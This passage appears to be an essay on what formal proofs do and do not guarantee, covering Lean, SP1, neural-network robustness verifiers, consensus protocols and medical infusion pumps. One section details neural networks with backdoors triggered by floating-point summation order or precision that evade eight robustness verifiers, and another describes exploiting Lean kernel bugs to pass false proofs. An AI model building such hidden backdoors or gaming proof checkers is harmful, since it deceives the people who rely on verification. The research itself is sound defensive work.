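One bug was in the archive module. A ZIP header gives the number of bytes of compressed data that follow, and the module requested that much memory without checking the number against the file's size. A 156-byte file whose header listed several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program makes this check first.

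The other bug was in Lean's runtime, and the same header field could trigger it. To store n bytes, the runtime needs n bytes plus 24 for its own bookkeeping. It calculates that sum with 64-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 and then start again at 0, like a car's odometer. A hostile header can set n to the largest possible value:

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23

The runtime therefore reserves about 23 bytes, too few even for the bookkeeping. It then reads up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes from the file into that space, and everything after the first few bytes overwrites neighbouring memory. Attackers can sometimes use such errors to take control of a program.

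The mistake does not show up in Lean's logic, where whole numbers have no maximum and 24 + n is always larger than n. The dose limiter failed in the same way, because time in its model could only move forward. Computer Things describes an earlier case of the whole-number mistake in published proofs of binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. The proofs assumed whole numbers have no maximum, but on a real machine the sum of two large positions can overflow.

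The runtime bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. The developers fixed it on 14 April and, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026), added overflow checks to all the relevant paths that reserve memory. An overflow there should now cause a crash, so a hostile archive could still stop a program that has only this fix, but it could no longer overwrite memory.

### How much credit the proof deserves

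kirancodes considers the clean result for the application code more remarkable than the bugs, and that seems right. C programs that handle ZIP files have a long history of memory errors, and an agent with every incentive to find one in lean-zip failed. It called the code "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed", without knowing about the proofs.

CompCert, a C compiler, is an older example of the same pattern. Its developers proved that its translation preserves a program's meaning. In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. As kirancodes recalls, they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. Researchers have since also found bugs at the edges of verified distributed systems.

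Still, the headline number makes the fuzzing look more informative about the round-trip theorem than it is. The fuzzers checked for crashes and memory errors, which Lean prevents in most programs even without a theorem about compression. A version of lean-zip without the theorem would probably have done about as well. For every input under the limit, the theorem rules out a decompressor that silently changes one byte, an error the fuzzing would probably have missed.

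Someone could have verified the archive module, though until recently the effort required would have been a good excuse not to. The team that verified seL4, an operating system kernel, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and coding, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). The same post describes language models proving detailed properties of a small decompression routine in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. If proofs take this little time and money, more of the work lies in deciding what to prove and checking that the theorem expresses it.

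### SP1 Hypercube

SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a short cryptographic receipt showing that it ran correctly. Others can check the receipt without rerunning the program, which is useful on a blockchain such as Ethereum. SP1 simulates a RISC-V processor, and in October 2025 Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 of its instructions in Lean. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), a review for the Ethereum Foundation, examined what the theorems covered.

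One of the 62 instructions, JALR, makes a program jump to another place in its code. Under the standard, the processor adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero, and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 did not set the last digit to zero, and it required the address to be a multiple of 4. If the sum is 1001, the program should jump to 1000, but in SP1 the address stays at 1001. Because 1001 is not a multiple of 4, the software crashes and produces no receipt.

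The theorem about JALR applies only when the original sum is a multiple of 4. This condition excludes every input for which the bug matters, because the last binary digit of a multiple of 4 is already zero and the missing step makes no difference. The step does matter for a sum of 1001, but the theorem does not apply to that sum.

Proving the hypothesis would not have exposed the bug either. The theorems establish *soundness*, meaning that any step SP1's constraints accept is correct. The JALR bug is a failure of *completeness*, because SP1 rejects a correct step. Soundness protects people who rely on a receipt from a false one, but it doesn't protect a service operator from a program that crashes the receipt generator. Compilers almost never produce such a jump, but an attacker could write one.

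Standard RISC-V tests revealed the problem. SP1 passed 62 of 64, failing the one for JALR and one for an instruction it had never implemented. Succinct fixed JALR in its next release.

Alex Hicks then had an AI agent go through all the theorems, list the assumptions of each and judge whether they were reasonable. The agent found that, because of a copying mistake, a theorem about the SLTI instruction had two contradictory hypotheses, one requiring a cell to be 0 and the other requiring the same cell to be 1. No input can satisfy both, so the theorem is true whatever its conclusion, and Lean's kernel was right to accept it. SP1's implementation of SLTI turned out to be correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove.

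The agent also found that the theorems for instructions that load two or four bytes from memory wrongly used a specification for loading one byte. In Gunton's final count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs.

| Instructions | State of the proof in the October 2025 code |
|---|---|
| 51 instructions | Complete and correct |
| SLTI | Contradictory hypotheses, so the theorem is empty |
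| JALR | Hypothesis excludes some valid inputs |
| LUI, AUIPC, LD | No theorem |
| LB, LBU | Unfinished proof |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | Unfinished proof of the wrong specification |

Even the 51 complete theorems each cover only one step of a program. In its announcement, Succinct listed further assumptions, including that the mechanism connecting the steps works and that memory stays consistent between them. The company did not list the empty theorem or the wrong specifications because it didn't know about them. A reader who took the list as complete would have been making a closed-world assumption.

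### Bugs in the proof checker

In 2025, Computer Things described bugs in proof checkers as far rarer than any other cause of failure in verified code. In the summer of 2026, people using AI found several such bugs in Lean within a few weeks.

The first fix came on 22 July, for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug let a malicious program get a false theorem past the kernel, but only if it ran in the same process. The Lean project pointed out that such a program already had simpler ways to do this. Comparator, the tool the project recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources, did not have this weakness.

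The second bug was more serious because it also got past comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel skipped a check in one unusual kind of definition, so it accepted the disproof. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they had a fix an hour later. Lean released the fix the same day.

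A second checker, the obvious protection, can also fail. Kumar's file passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker in another programming language, through an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug. By 10 August, Lean had fixed several more kernel bugs, at least one of which could also have got past comparator.

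The compiler can cause similar trouble. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* exploited a function for cutting up text. Given an extremely large position, the compiled function returned the whole text, while its logical definition returned nothing. These results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The exploit requires an option that lets a proof use the output of compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean shows that a theorem relies on this option when a user lists the theorem's axioms.

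These exploits all rely on strange constructions that ordinary proofs don't need, so existing theorems are probably safe. AI provers make the risk harder to judge, because a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept could find such a construction without anyone intending to cheat.

### What a robustness verifier proves

Proofs about neural networks have similar gaps. A change to a picture that is too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different answer. Robustness verifiers try to rule this out for a particular image x and a distance ε by proving that

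for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x)

One common method starts with the range of values each pixel may take. The verifier works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron in the first layer can take, then does the same for each later layer through to the output. The image is robust if the lowest score for the correct class is still above the highest score for every other class. A verifier is *sound* if every image it reports as robust really is. The result covers only images close to x, so it provides no guarantee for data unlike the training data.

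In the proof, the network calculates with exact real numbers. In use, it almost always calculates in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the rest. Double precision keeps about 16 decimal digits, and near 10¹⁶ the numbers it can represent are 2 apart. The computer therefore rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 down to 10¹⁶, and the order of the operations changes the answer:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ = 0

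(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

A neuron typically adds up a long list of numbers. A graphics processor divides the list among many units and combines their partial sums in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and how many images it processes at once. The order can also vary from one run to the next. Changing the order changes the rounding error in the total. The difference is normally tiny, but someone who chooses the network's weights can make it large.

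### Networks that behave differently on another machine

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks to exploit this. They took an existing classifier of handwritten digits, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and added neurons that calculate a sum whose result depends on the machine. That result switches on a backdoor that makes the network give wrong answers.

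Their hardest sum to analyse contains 512 ones, a large number ω, and −ω. In double precision ω is 2⁵³, the point at which adding 1 first has no effect after rounding. If the machine adds the ones first, it gets 512 and the network behaves normally. If it starts with ω, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the total is 0, which switches on the backdoor. In exact arithmetic the sum is always 512, so a proof about the exact network can correctly conclude that the backdoor never switches on.

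Szász and colleagues built five networks with backdoors. The order of additions triggers three of them, and the arithmetic precision triggers the other two, one in 32-bit and the other in 64-bit. A network classified 98.11% of test images correctly with its backdoor off and 0.11% with it on. The first order-sensitive network, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, scored 0.11% when it received the images one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten.

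They then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. β-CROWN ran in three configurations, so there were ten setups in all. A verifier passed only if it certified none of the images as robust.

| Network | Backdoor switched on in use | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | In 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
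| Order 2 | In 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order 3 (the sum of 512 ones) | In 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Precision | At the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |

All the verifiers caught the first network because the ranges they calculate happen to include the dangerous result. Szász and colleagues regard the four successes on the second network as luck, because they prove that methods of this kind are not guaranteed to cover every result the machine might produce. The exception is when the verifier adds the numbers in a suitable order.

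The third backdoor never switched on in any environment the researchers tried, so missing it arguably did no harm. They reply that a verifier should allow for every order in which a complex system might add numbers, because nobody can list them all. The precision result is harder to dismiss, because developers often run networks at a lower precision to save time and memory. A network could pass verification in 64-bit arithmetic and then fail on nearly every image after a routine change to 32-bit.

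### What a practical verifier would have to assume

Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that solves the problem, and they believe any practical one will need strong assumptions about the machine. The machine would have to perform its operations in a fixed order, and the verifier would have to follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules. They prove that the range method is sound under these conditions. But a new graphics card, a library update or a different batch size could change the order, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

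The alternative is to find the worst order of addition, which covers all the others. Szász and colleagues suspect that there is no efficient way to find it, and they show that obvious candidates, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always give the worst result. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and makes the rounding error easier to bound.

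A later study, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), bounds the rounding error itself. It started from a formally verified robustness checker that calculated with exact fractions. For each rival class, the checker takes the margin m, which is the correct class's lead over that rival, and a number L that limits how fast the lead can shrink as the image changes. It certifies the image if m > L·ε for every rival. L is usually an overestimate, so the check has some slack, which might be enough to absorb any rounding in the network.

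For three ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. A search of the certified test images found no false certificates at the distances people normally use.

Murray then altered the digit classifier by adding one million to the value of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the addition in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but it causes large rounding errors in floating point. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the checker certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that the network classified differently. Similar changes to a network that classifies images of clothing and one that classifies small photographs produced 204 and 370 false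 certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. The true numbers may be higher, because the search could miss cases.

On this evidence, rounding poses little risk to a developer who trains and verifies a small network. The risk is greater for someone who downloads a network from a stranger, because the altered version looks just as accurate and gets almost as many certificates.

Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin:

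m > L·ε + D

D is a proven limit on how much rounding can change the margin for any image within distance ε. The new check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. It rejected few genuine ones except on the photographs, where extra measurements restored most of those lost. D grows with the size of the numbers inside the network, so a network with 2⁵³ hidden among its weights should fail the check too.

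The new method still relies on some things that are trusted without proof. A proof checker has verified the mathematics, but the theory assumes the standard rules for rounding. A separate Python program issues the certificates, and no proof covers it.

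## Lost messages, late messages and wrong clocks

A pump controlled by another computer receives no commands most of the time, usually because none has been sent. But a command may also be delayed or lost in the network, or the other computer may have crashed. If the pump keeps running until a stop command arrives, its program treats the absence of a command as meaning that there is no reason to stop. The prescribing program made the same mistake when it treated an empty allergy list as meaning that the patient had no allergies.

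Proofs about machines that communicate make assumptions about how long messages can take. A stronger assumption lets engineers prove more, but a real network is more likely to violate it.

### Three timing models

*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) describes timing with two upper limits. Δ limits how long a message takes to arrive, and Φ limits how many times faster one processor can run than another.

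- In a *synchronous* system, both limits exist and the designer knows them. If messages take at most one second and the other machine answers at once, a reply that has not come after two seconds will never come.
- In an *asynchronous* system, there are no limits. A message may take a second or a year, so a machine that has crashed looks the same as one that is slow.
- In a *partially synchronous* system, either the limits exist but nobody knows them, or known limits begin to hold only at some unknown moment, the *global stabilisation time*.

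In the second kind of partial synchrony, the network exceeds the limits for a while and then stays within them. No real network stays within them forever, but Dwork and colleagues point out that the limits need to hold only until the machines have finished their task.

Researchers compare the models using a problem called *consensus*. Suppose several hospital servers hold copies of a drug order and must agree on whether a doctor has cancelled it. Every working server must eventually decide, and no two may decide differently. If all the servers start with the same answer, they must decide on it. The table, which Dwork and colleagues compiled from their own proofs and earlier work, gives the number of servers needed to tolerate t faulty ones.

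| Timing model | Faulty servers stop and stay silent | Faulty servers send anything, but cannot forge signatures | Faulty servers send anything, and there are no signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Any number can fail | Any number can fail | 3t + 1 |
| Partially synchronous messages | 2t + 1 | 3t + 1 | 3t + 1 |
| Asynchronous | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

### Why one possible crash can block a decision

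The bottom row comes from *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985). They assumed that the network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, and that at most one machine stops. They still proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if there is no limit on delays.

The proof calls a state *bivalent* if both decisions are still possible, and it has two main steps.

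First, some starting state is bivalent. Suppose each starting state led to only one decision. Arrange the starting states in a chain so that neighbours differ in one server's initial answer. Somewhere in the chain, a state that leads to "keep" is next to one that leads to "cancel", and the two differ only in the initial answer of one server, p. If p crashes before it sends anything, the other servers cannot distinguish the two states, so they decide the same way in both, which contradicts the supposition.

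Second, from any bivalent state, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the system in a bivalent state. If it couldn't, the decision would at some point depend on which of two steps a single server took first. The other servers must be able to decide without that server, because it may have crashed, but they can't determine which step came first without it.

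With unlucky timing, the second step can repeat forever, so the network delivers every message but the servers never decide. This can happen even if no server crashes, because the servers can't wait for one another when one of them might have crashed.

Fischer and colleagues called for more realistic timing assumptions or weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision with probability 1, rather than concluding that consensus is hopeless in practice. They also gave a protocol that works without any timing limits if a majority of the servers are running at the start and none of those crashes later. Any proof that a group of servers will always reach a decision despite crashes must rely on timing, chance or some other extra assumption, and readers should look for that assumption.

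### Keeping safety independent of timing

Dwork and colleagues distinguished *safety* properties from *termination* properties. A safety property means that nothing bad ever happens, such as two servers disagreeing. A termination property means that something good eventually happens, in this case that every working server decides. Their protocols keep the servers from disagreeing however late the messages are, and only termination depends on the network recovering.

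They argue that if a protocol solves consensus whenever the network starts behaving well at some unknown moment, it must also be safe when the network never recovers. If late messages could make two servers disagree, the disagreement would happen at some definite time. The network might start behaving well just after that, and the protocol would already have failed in a case where it was supposed to work.

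The difference matters when a broken switch cuts off one of three servers. Suppose a server may decide alone after hearing nothing for five seconds. This is safe in a synchronous network, because five seconds of silence means the others have crashed. But with a broken switch, the isolated server may keep the drug order while the other two cancel it. If a decision instead needs two votes, and no server may vote both ways, the isolated server has to wait, but no delay can produce two conflicting decisions. Real protocols use several rounds of voting so that a split vote doesn't block them for good.

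When the paper won the 2007 Dijkstra Prize, the conference DISC (2007) credited it with giving practitioners "the right tool for building fault tolerant systems". Designers don't always follow its lesson. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for hours. In its official summary, Amazon traced the failure to the system that maintains the list of network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on.

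Several copies of a program updated that list from a series of plans. Each copy checked that its plan was newer than the current one before starting to apply it. One copy ran unusually slowly. By the time it reached the main DynamoDB entry, its check was out of date, and it replaced a newer plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan as obsolete, which left the entry with no addresses. Engineers had to repair it by hand.

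The check was useful only if little time passed between checking and writing, so the safety property "never replace a newer plan with an older one" depended on speed. If the program had compared the plans in the same indivisible step as the write, a delay could have made the update late but could not have caused it to overwrite a newer plan.

### Bugs in three verified systems

In the mid-2010s, three research teams built IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months searching these systems for bugs, including mistakes in the protocols. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) reports that they found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols.

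| Location or cause | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | 5 | Chapar applied the same update twice when the network duplicated a message |
| Disk operations | 3 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one |
| Resource limits | 3 | A Verdi server ran out of stack memory when another server fell over 500,000 requests behind |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once |
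| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported programs as verified after the prover had crashed |

The first three rows belong to what Fonseca and colleagues call the *shim layer*, which connects the verified code to the operating system and the network. The bugs in it were serious, and nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang.

Chapar's communication bugs arose because its algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose, duplicate or reorder messages. In one test, a user stored a placeholder and then replaced it with a request, and a second user replied to the request. The network then delivered the placeholder again, and the server let it overwrite the request. A third user saw the reply but not the request. Losing a single message also permanently hid an update from users of the receiving server, and could block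 later updates that depended on it.

Chapar's developers replied that the guarantee holds if the communication properties in their model hold. They were right about the abstract guarantee, but UDP doesn't have those properties.

Two other bugs were closed-world errors. After a crash, Verdi tried to open its saved snapshot and treated any failure as meaning that no snapshot existed. A temporary memory shortage could therefore make a server respond as though its earlier operations had never happened. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading after the line that gave the verifier's error count. If the prover had crashed, that count could be zero, and the tool would miss the next message, which reported the crash.

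IronFleet's specification didn't cover duplicate requests. The program as written filtered them out anyway, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about this gap and didn't regard it as a bug. They added a comment to make the limit clear.

For comparison, the researchers sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Twelve of the 555 bugs were in the protocols. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, every unverified system had at least one protocol bug and the verified systems had none, which is good evidence that the proofs worked.

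The 2026 test of lean-zip similarly found bugs around the verified code but none inside it. Proofs about distributed systems also cover more than they used to. None of the three systems in the 2017 study ran several threads at once, but in 2023 Sharma and colleagues presented Grove, a library for proofs about systems that combine threads, crashes, unreliable networks and permissions that expire after a set time. Such permissions are also useful for controlling a medical pump.

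### Stopping an opioid pump

After surgery, a patient may get pain relief from a pump that delivers an opioid at a steady rate and gives an extra dose, or *bolus*, at the press of a button. An overdose can stop the patient's breathing. Pumps limit the number of doses, but *A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems* (Feng, King and colleagues, 2014) lists ways patients can still get too much. A nurse may program the pump wrongly or load the wrong concentration, or a visitor may press the button.

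Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and their colleagues therefore studied a system that adds a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures heart rate and blood oxygen. A controller reads the measurements over a network and stops the pump if they suggest that breathing is weakening.

Mangharam and Pappas (2012), in *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS*, set out the timing argument. They define an alarming range of measurements and a more dangerous critical range. Let t_crit be the shortest time in which a patient could pass from the start of the alarming range to the critical one. The pump stops in time if the worst delays in the chain add up to no more than t_crit:

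1 s (oximeter) + 0.5 s (network) + 0.2 s (controller) + 0.1 s (pump's processing) + 2 s (stopping) = 3.8 s ≤ t_crit

The team used a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, to verify that the modelled patient never enters the critical range. The half-second allowed for the network is the Δ of a synchronous system, the known upper limit on message delay. If somebody unplugs the cable, the stop command never arrives, and the total delay has no upper limit. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* notes that the approach needs a reliable network with tight limits on delivery times.

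Arney, Pajic and colleagues showed in *Toward Patient Safety in Closed-Loop Medical Device Systems* (2010) that a simple controller from earlier work could not guarantee the patient's safety under certain failures. They described a more complex controller that could.

### Permissions that expire

Mangharam and Pappas propose that the controller send the pump permission to run for a limited time, instead of separate start and stop commands. Feng and colleagues call such a permission a "ticket". The controller keeps sending new tickets while the patient's readings are good. If the link fails, the current ticket expires and the pump stops.

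If the pump delivers the drug at a rate r and each permission lasts for a time d, the amount it delivers after the link fails is at most

r × d

If a pump infuses 6 mg an hour and each permission lasts ten minutes, the most it can deliver after the link fails is 6 mg/h × 1/6 h = 1 mg. This happens when the link fails just after a new permission arrives. If the pump relied on a stop command instead, it could continue to deliver 6 mg every hour until someone noticed or its own dose limits took effect. The formula covers only the steady infusion, so a permission must also limit boluses. If it allows one bolus of 1 mg, the maximum is 2 mg.

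It also matters when the ten minutes begin. If the pump counts from the moment a permission arrives, and the network has held the message for twenty minutes, the pump may run on an outdated decision. The pump can instead send a numbered request and start its own timer when it does. The reply then allows it to run until ten minutes after the request, so if the reply takes four minutes, only six remain. A late reply can only shorten the infusion, and a duplicate changes nothing because it refers to an old request. Because the pump does the timing, it doesn't need to agree with the controller on the time of day.

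This design no longer relies on the network to stop the pump, but it has other assumptions:

- The pump's timer must work. If it runs 1% slow, a ten-minute permission lasts about six seconds too long, which adds 0.01 mg. If it stops, the permission never expires.
- The pump must interpret permissions correctly, and its motor must actually stop.
- The drug must act slowly enough. A patient who was safe at the last good reading must be able to tolerate another 1 mg, as well as the delayed effect of the drug already in the body.
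- The readings must be good enough to justify each permission. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* notes that calibration errors in pulse oximeters cause staff to miss low oxygen in patients with darker skin. A controller could renew such a patient's permission every few minutes while the patient's oxygen level was dangerously low.

The assumption about the drug is stronger than it looks, because the patient has to remain safe for much longer when the network fails. With a working network and a separate stop command, the pump stops within 3.8 seconds. Without the network, it may run for another ten minutes. Shortening the permission to one minute would reduce the maximum infusion to 0.1 mg, but then any interruption longer than a minute would stop the patient's pain relief. It makes sense to use both methods, with stop commands for speed and expiring permissions in case the commands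 don't arrive.

Feng and colleagues argue that an undelivered ticket adds no risk compared with an ordinary pump, because tickets can only stop an infusion that would otherwise continue. Even a wrong ticket adds none if the pump handles it correctly. But the comparison assumes that nurses behave as they did before. They may check a patient less often because they trust the automatic system, or give more drug because they expect it to correct mistakes. Feng and colleagues list this hazard and would address it with training and an alarm for system failures. The assumption about nurses' behavior is probably the hardest one here to test before the system is in use.

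The design also assumes that stopping the infusion is safe. For an opioid this is reasonable for a while, although the patient may be in pain. Stopping would be dangerous with a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, and too much or too little insulin is harmful. ICU Medical's patent *Fail-safe drug infusion therapy system* describes a compromise in which the part that runs the pump motor continues treatment for a limited time after losing contact with the part that nurses operate.

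### How many messages can go missing

A pump that stopped whenever one message went missing would be of little use, so designers often assume a limit on losses. A *bounded-loss assumption* states that at most k messages are missing from any m in a row. If xᵢ is 1 when message i is lost and 0 when it arrives, the assumption is that for every i,

xᵢ + xᵢ₊₁ + … + xᵢ₊ₘ₋₁ ≤ k

If k is smaller than m, at most k messages in a row can go missing. Suppose the oximeter sends a reading every second and at most two of any three go missing. The longest gap between received readings is then three seconds instead of one, so the worst delay in the opioid example rises from 3.8 to 5.8 seconds. The proof still works if t_crit is at least 5.8 seconds.

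The assumption that three readings in a row will never go missing is unlikely to hold, even if the network loses only 1% of messages and each loss is independent of the others. In that case, the chance of losing three in a row is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. At one reading a second, there are 86,400 chances a day for such a run to start, so it would happen about once every twelve days for each patient.

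The real figure may be far worse, because the multiplication is valid only if each loss is independent of the others. Messages often go missing together, for example when a switch restarts or someone trips over a cable. Suppose that all the losses come from outages lasting one minute. The network still loses 1% of its messages, or 864 a day, but now they come in about fourteen blocks of 60. Each block contains 58 sets of three consecutive readings, so the chance that any given three are all missing is

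0.01 × 58/60 ≈ 0.0097

or nearly one in a hundred. That is almost 10,000 times the first estimate, although the average loss rate is the same. An engineer who recorded only the average could not tell the two networks apart.

Adding a second link may help less than expected. If each link is down 1% of the time and they fail independently, both will be down 0.01% of the time, but links that share a switch or a power supply may fail together. Losses may also be more common when the readings matter most, because staff may move the bed, disconnect equipment or pull a sensor loose when a patient deteriorates.

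*A Framework for the Safe Interoperability of Medical Devices* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2010) presents a system that tolerates a few lost messages and stays safe if more are lost. Its main example is airway surgery, in which a laser can start a fire if the patient's oxygen supply is still on. The paper cites an estimate of about 100 such fires a year in American hospitals.

The controller in their system divides time into short cycles. In each cycle it sends every device a plan covering several cycles ahead, and the last entry is a fail-safe mode:

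1. If a new plan arrives, the device follows its first entry.
2. If the next message is lost, the device moves on to the second entry.
3. If messages keep going missing, the device reaches the fail-safe mode and stays there until a new plan arrives.

A short run of losses therefore causes no interruption, and a long one leads to a mode the designers chose for a dead network. However, the controller may not know which plan each device is following. The laser may have received the latest plan while the oxygen supply is still following an older one. Kim and colleagues therefore add a filter that checks, before the controller sends a plan, whether it would be safe even if messages were lost.

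Safety no longer depends on a limit on lost messages, which now affects only how often the surgery is interrupted. The design still assumes that each device receives its first plan when it connects and that the devices agree on which cycle they are in. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* notes that the design also requires a controller the devices can trust.

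### When clocks disagree

Machines can use a reading's time stamp to calculate how old it is. Suppose a monitor's clock is five minutes fast. If a reading is delayed five minutes in the network, a pump with a correct clock will treat it as new. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of systems that automatically control blood-pressure drugs, includes synchronised time stamps among the things such systems need to work well together.

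Computers usually synchronise their clocks by exchanging messages, so synchronisation also depends on message delays. Suppose the monitor sends a request at 10:00:00.0 by its own clock. A time server stamps it 10:00:05.3 and replies at once, and the reply arrives at 10:00:00.4 by the monitor's clock. The round trip took 0.4 seconds. If each direction took 0.2 seconds, the monitor's clock read 10:00:00.2 when the server's read 10:00:05.3, so the monitor's clock is 5.1 seconds slow.

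The monitor can't check that assumption. If the request took all of the 0.4 seconds, the monitor's clock is only 4.9 seconds slow, and if the reply did, it is 5.3 seconds slow. The error can be as large as half the round trip, even if the server's clock is perfect. On a network with no limit on delays, a designer can't know in advance how large this error could be.

A well-synchronised clock can also cause a failure. At midnight UTC at the start of 2017, timekeepers added a leap second to keep official time in step with the Earth's rotation. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, had a program that measured response times by subtracting one clock reading from another. On some machines the clock stepped back, and the subtraction gave a negative number. A later step in the program crashed when it received that number, so some users could not reach websites. In its report,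 Cloudflare blamed the assumption that time cannot go backwards, which also made the dose limiter fail.

The program was written in Go, and later that year Go's developers changed the language's standard clock function to record a second time value that never goes backwards. This value works for measuring elapsed time on one machine, but another machine can't use it to work out how old a message is. A pump can avoid comparing clocks by requesting a new measurement from the monitor and timing the reply with its own clock. If the reply takes three seconds, the measurement is at most three seconds old, provided the monitor took it after the request arrived rather than sending a stored value.

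## Insulin dosing: proofs about blood sugar that depend on a sensor

A reading can arrive on time and still be wrong. The opioid controller used its readings only to decide whether the pump should stop. An insulin controller uses each reading to calculate how much of a dangerous drug to give, so an error in the reading causes an error in the dose.

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take up glucose (sugar) from the blood. They have to inject it. Too much can kill in hours and too little in days, as Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues point out in *GlucOS* (2024, revised in 2025). An automated insulin delivery system does much of this work for them, in a loop with four parts:

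- A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, typically every five minutes.
- A control algorithm, often running on a phone, calculates how much insulin to give.
- A pump injects the insulin under the skin.
- The patient's body absorbs the insulin and glucose falls, which changes the next reading.

Engineers can prove properties of the dosing algorithm, but they have to assume how the sensor, the pump and the patient will behave. The body can take up to six hours to absorb a dose, and nobody can take the insulin back out, so an overdose keeps lowering glucose long after the system detects it.

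### How much sensor error a dose can tolerate

Doctors usually want glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The following calculation shows how accurate a sensor must be for a single dose to achieve that. It is an illustration, not clinical advice, because real systems also account for meals and insulin that is still active.

Let g be the patient's true glucose and e the sensor's error, so that the reading is g + e. Suppose the reading is above a target of 110 mg/dL, and the program gives exactly the dose that would bring glucose from the reading down to the target. That dose lowers glucose by g + e − 110. The patient therefore ends at

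g − (g + e − 110) = 110 − e

The starting value cancels out, so only the error matters. The result lies between 70 and 180 only if

−70 ≤ e ≤ +40

The guarantee holds if the sensor reads up to 70 mg/dL too low, but only up to 40 too high, because the target is closer to the lower glucose limit. Sensor makers usually state errors as percentages, and the 40 mg/dL limit is 22% of a true glucose of 180 but only 10% of 400.

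The calculation also assumes that the program knows how strongly the patient responds to insulin. If the patient responds k times as strongly as assumed, glucose ends at

g − k(g + e − 110)

With k = 1.5 and a perfectly accurate reading of 250, that is 250 − 1.5 × 140 = 40, which is dangerously low.

| True glucose | Reading | Patient's response | Glucose ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | As assumed | 110 |
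| 250 | 180 | As assumed | 180 |
| 250 | 290 | As assumed | 70 |
| 250 | 310 | As assumed | 50 |
| 250 | 250 | 1.5 times as strong | 40 |
| 180 | 180 | 1.5 times as strong | 75 |
| 180 | 190 | 1.5 times as strong | 60 |

In the last row, two deviations that would each be harmless alone combine to cause a bad result. An engineer who worked out the tolerances for the sensor and the patient separately would miss this.

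A real controller takes a new reading every few minutes instead of relying on one large dose, so it can give less insulin if glucose is falling faster than expected. This helps with a patient who responds too strongly, although it can't undo the doses already given. Repeated readings don't correct a steady sensor error e. A controller that brings the reading to 110 still leaves the true glucose at 110 − e, as the single dose did.

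### The Glycemic Safety Tube theorem

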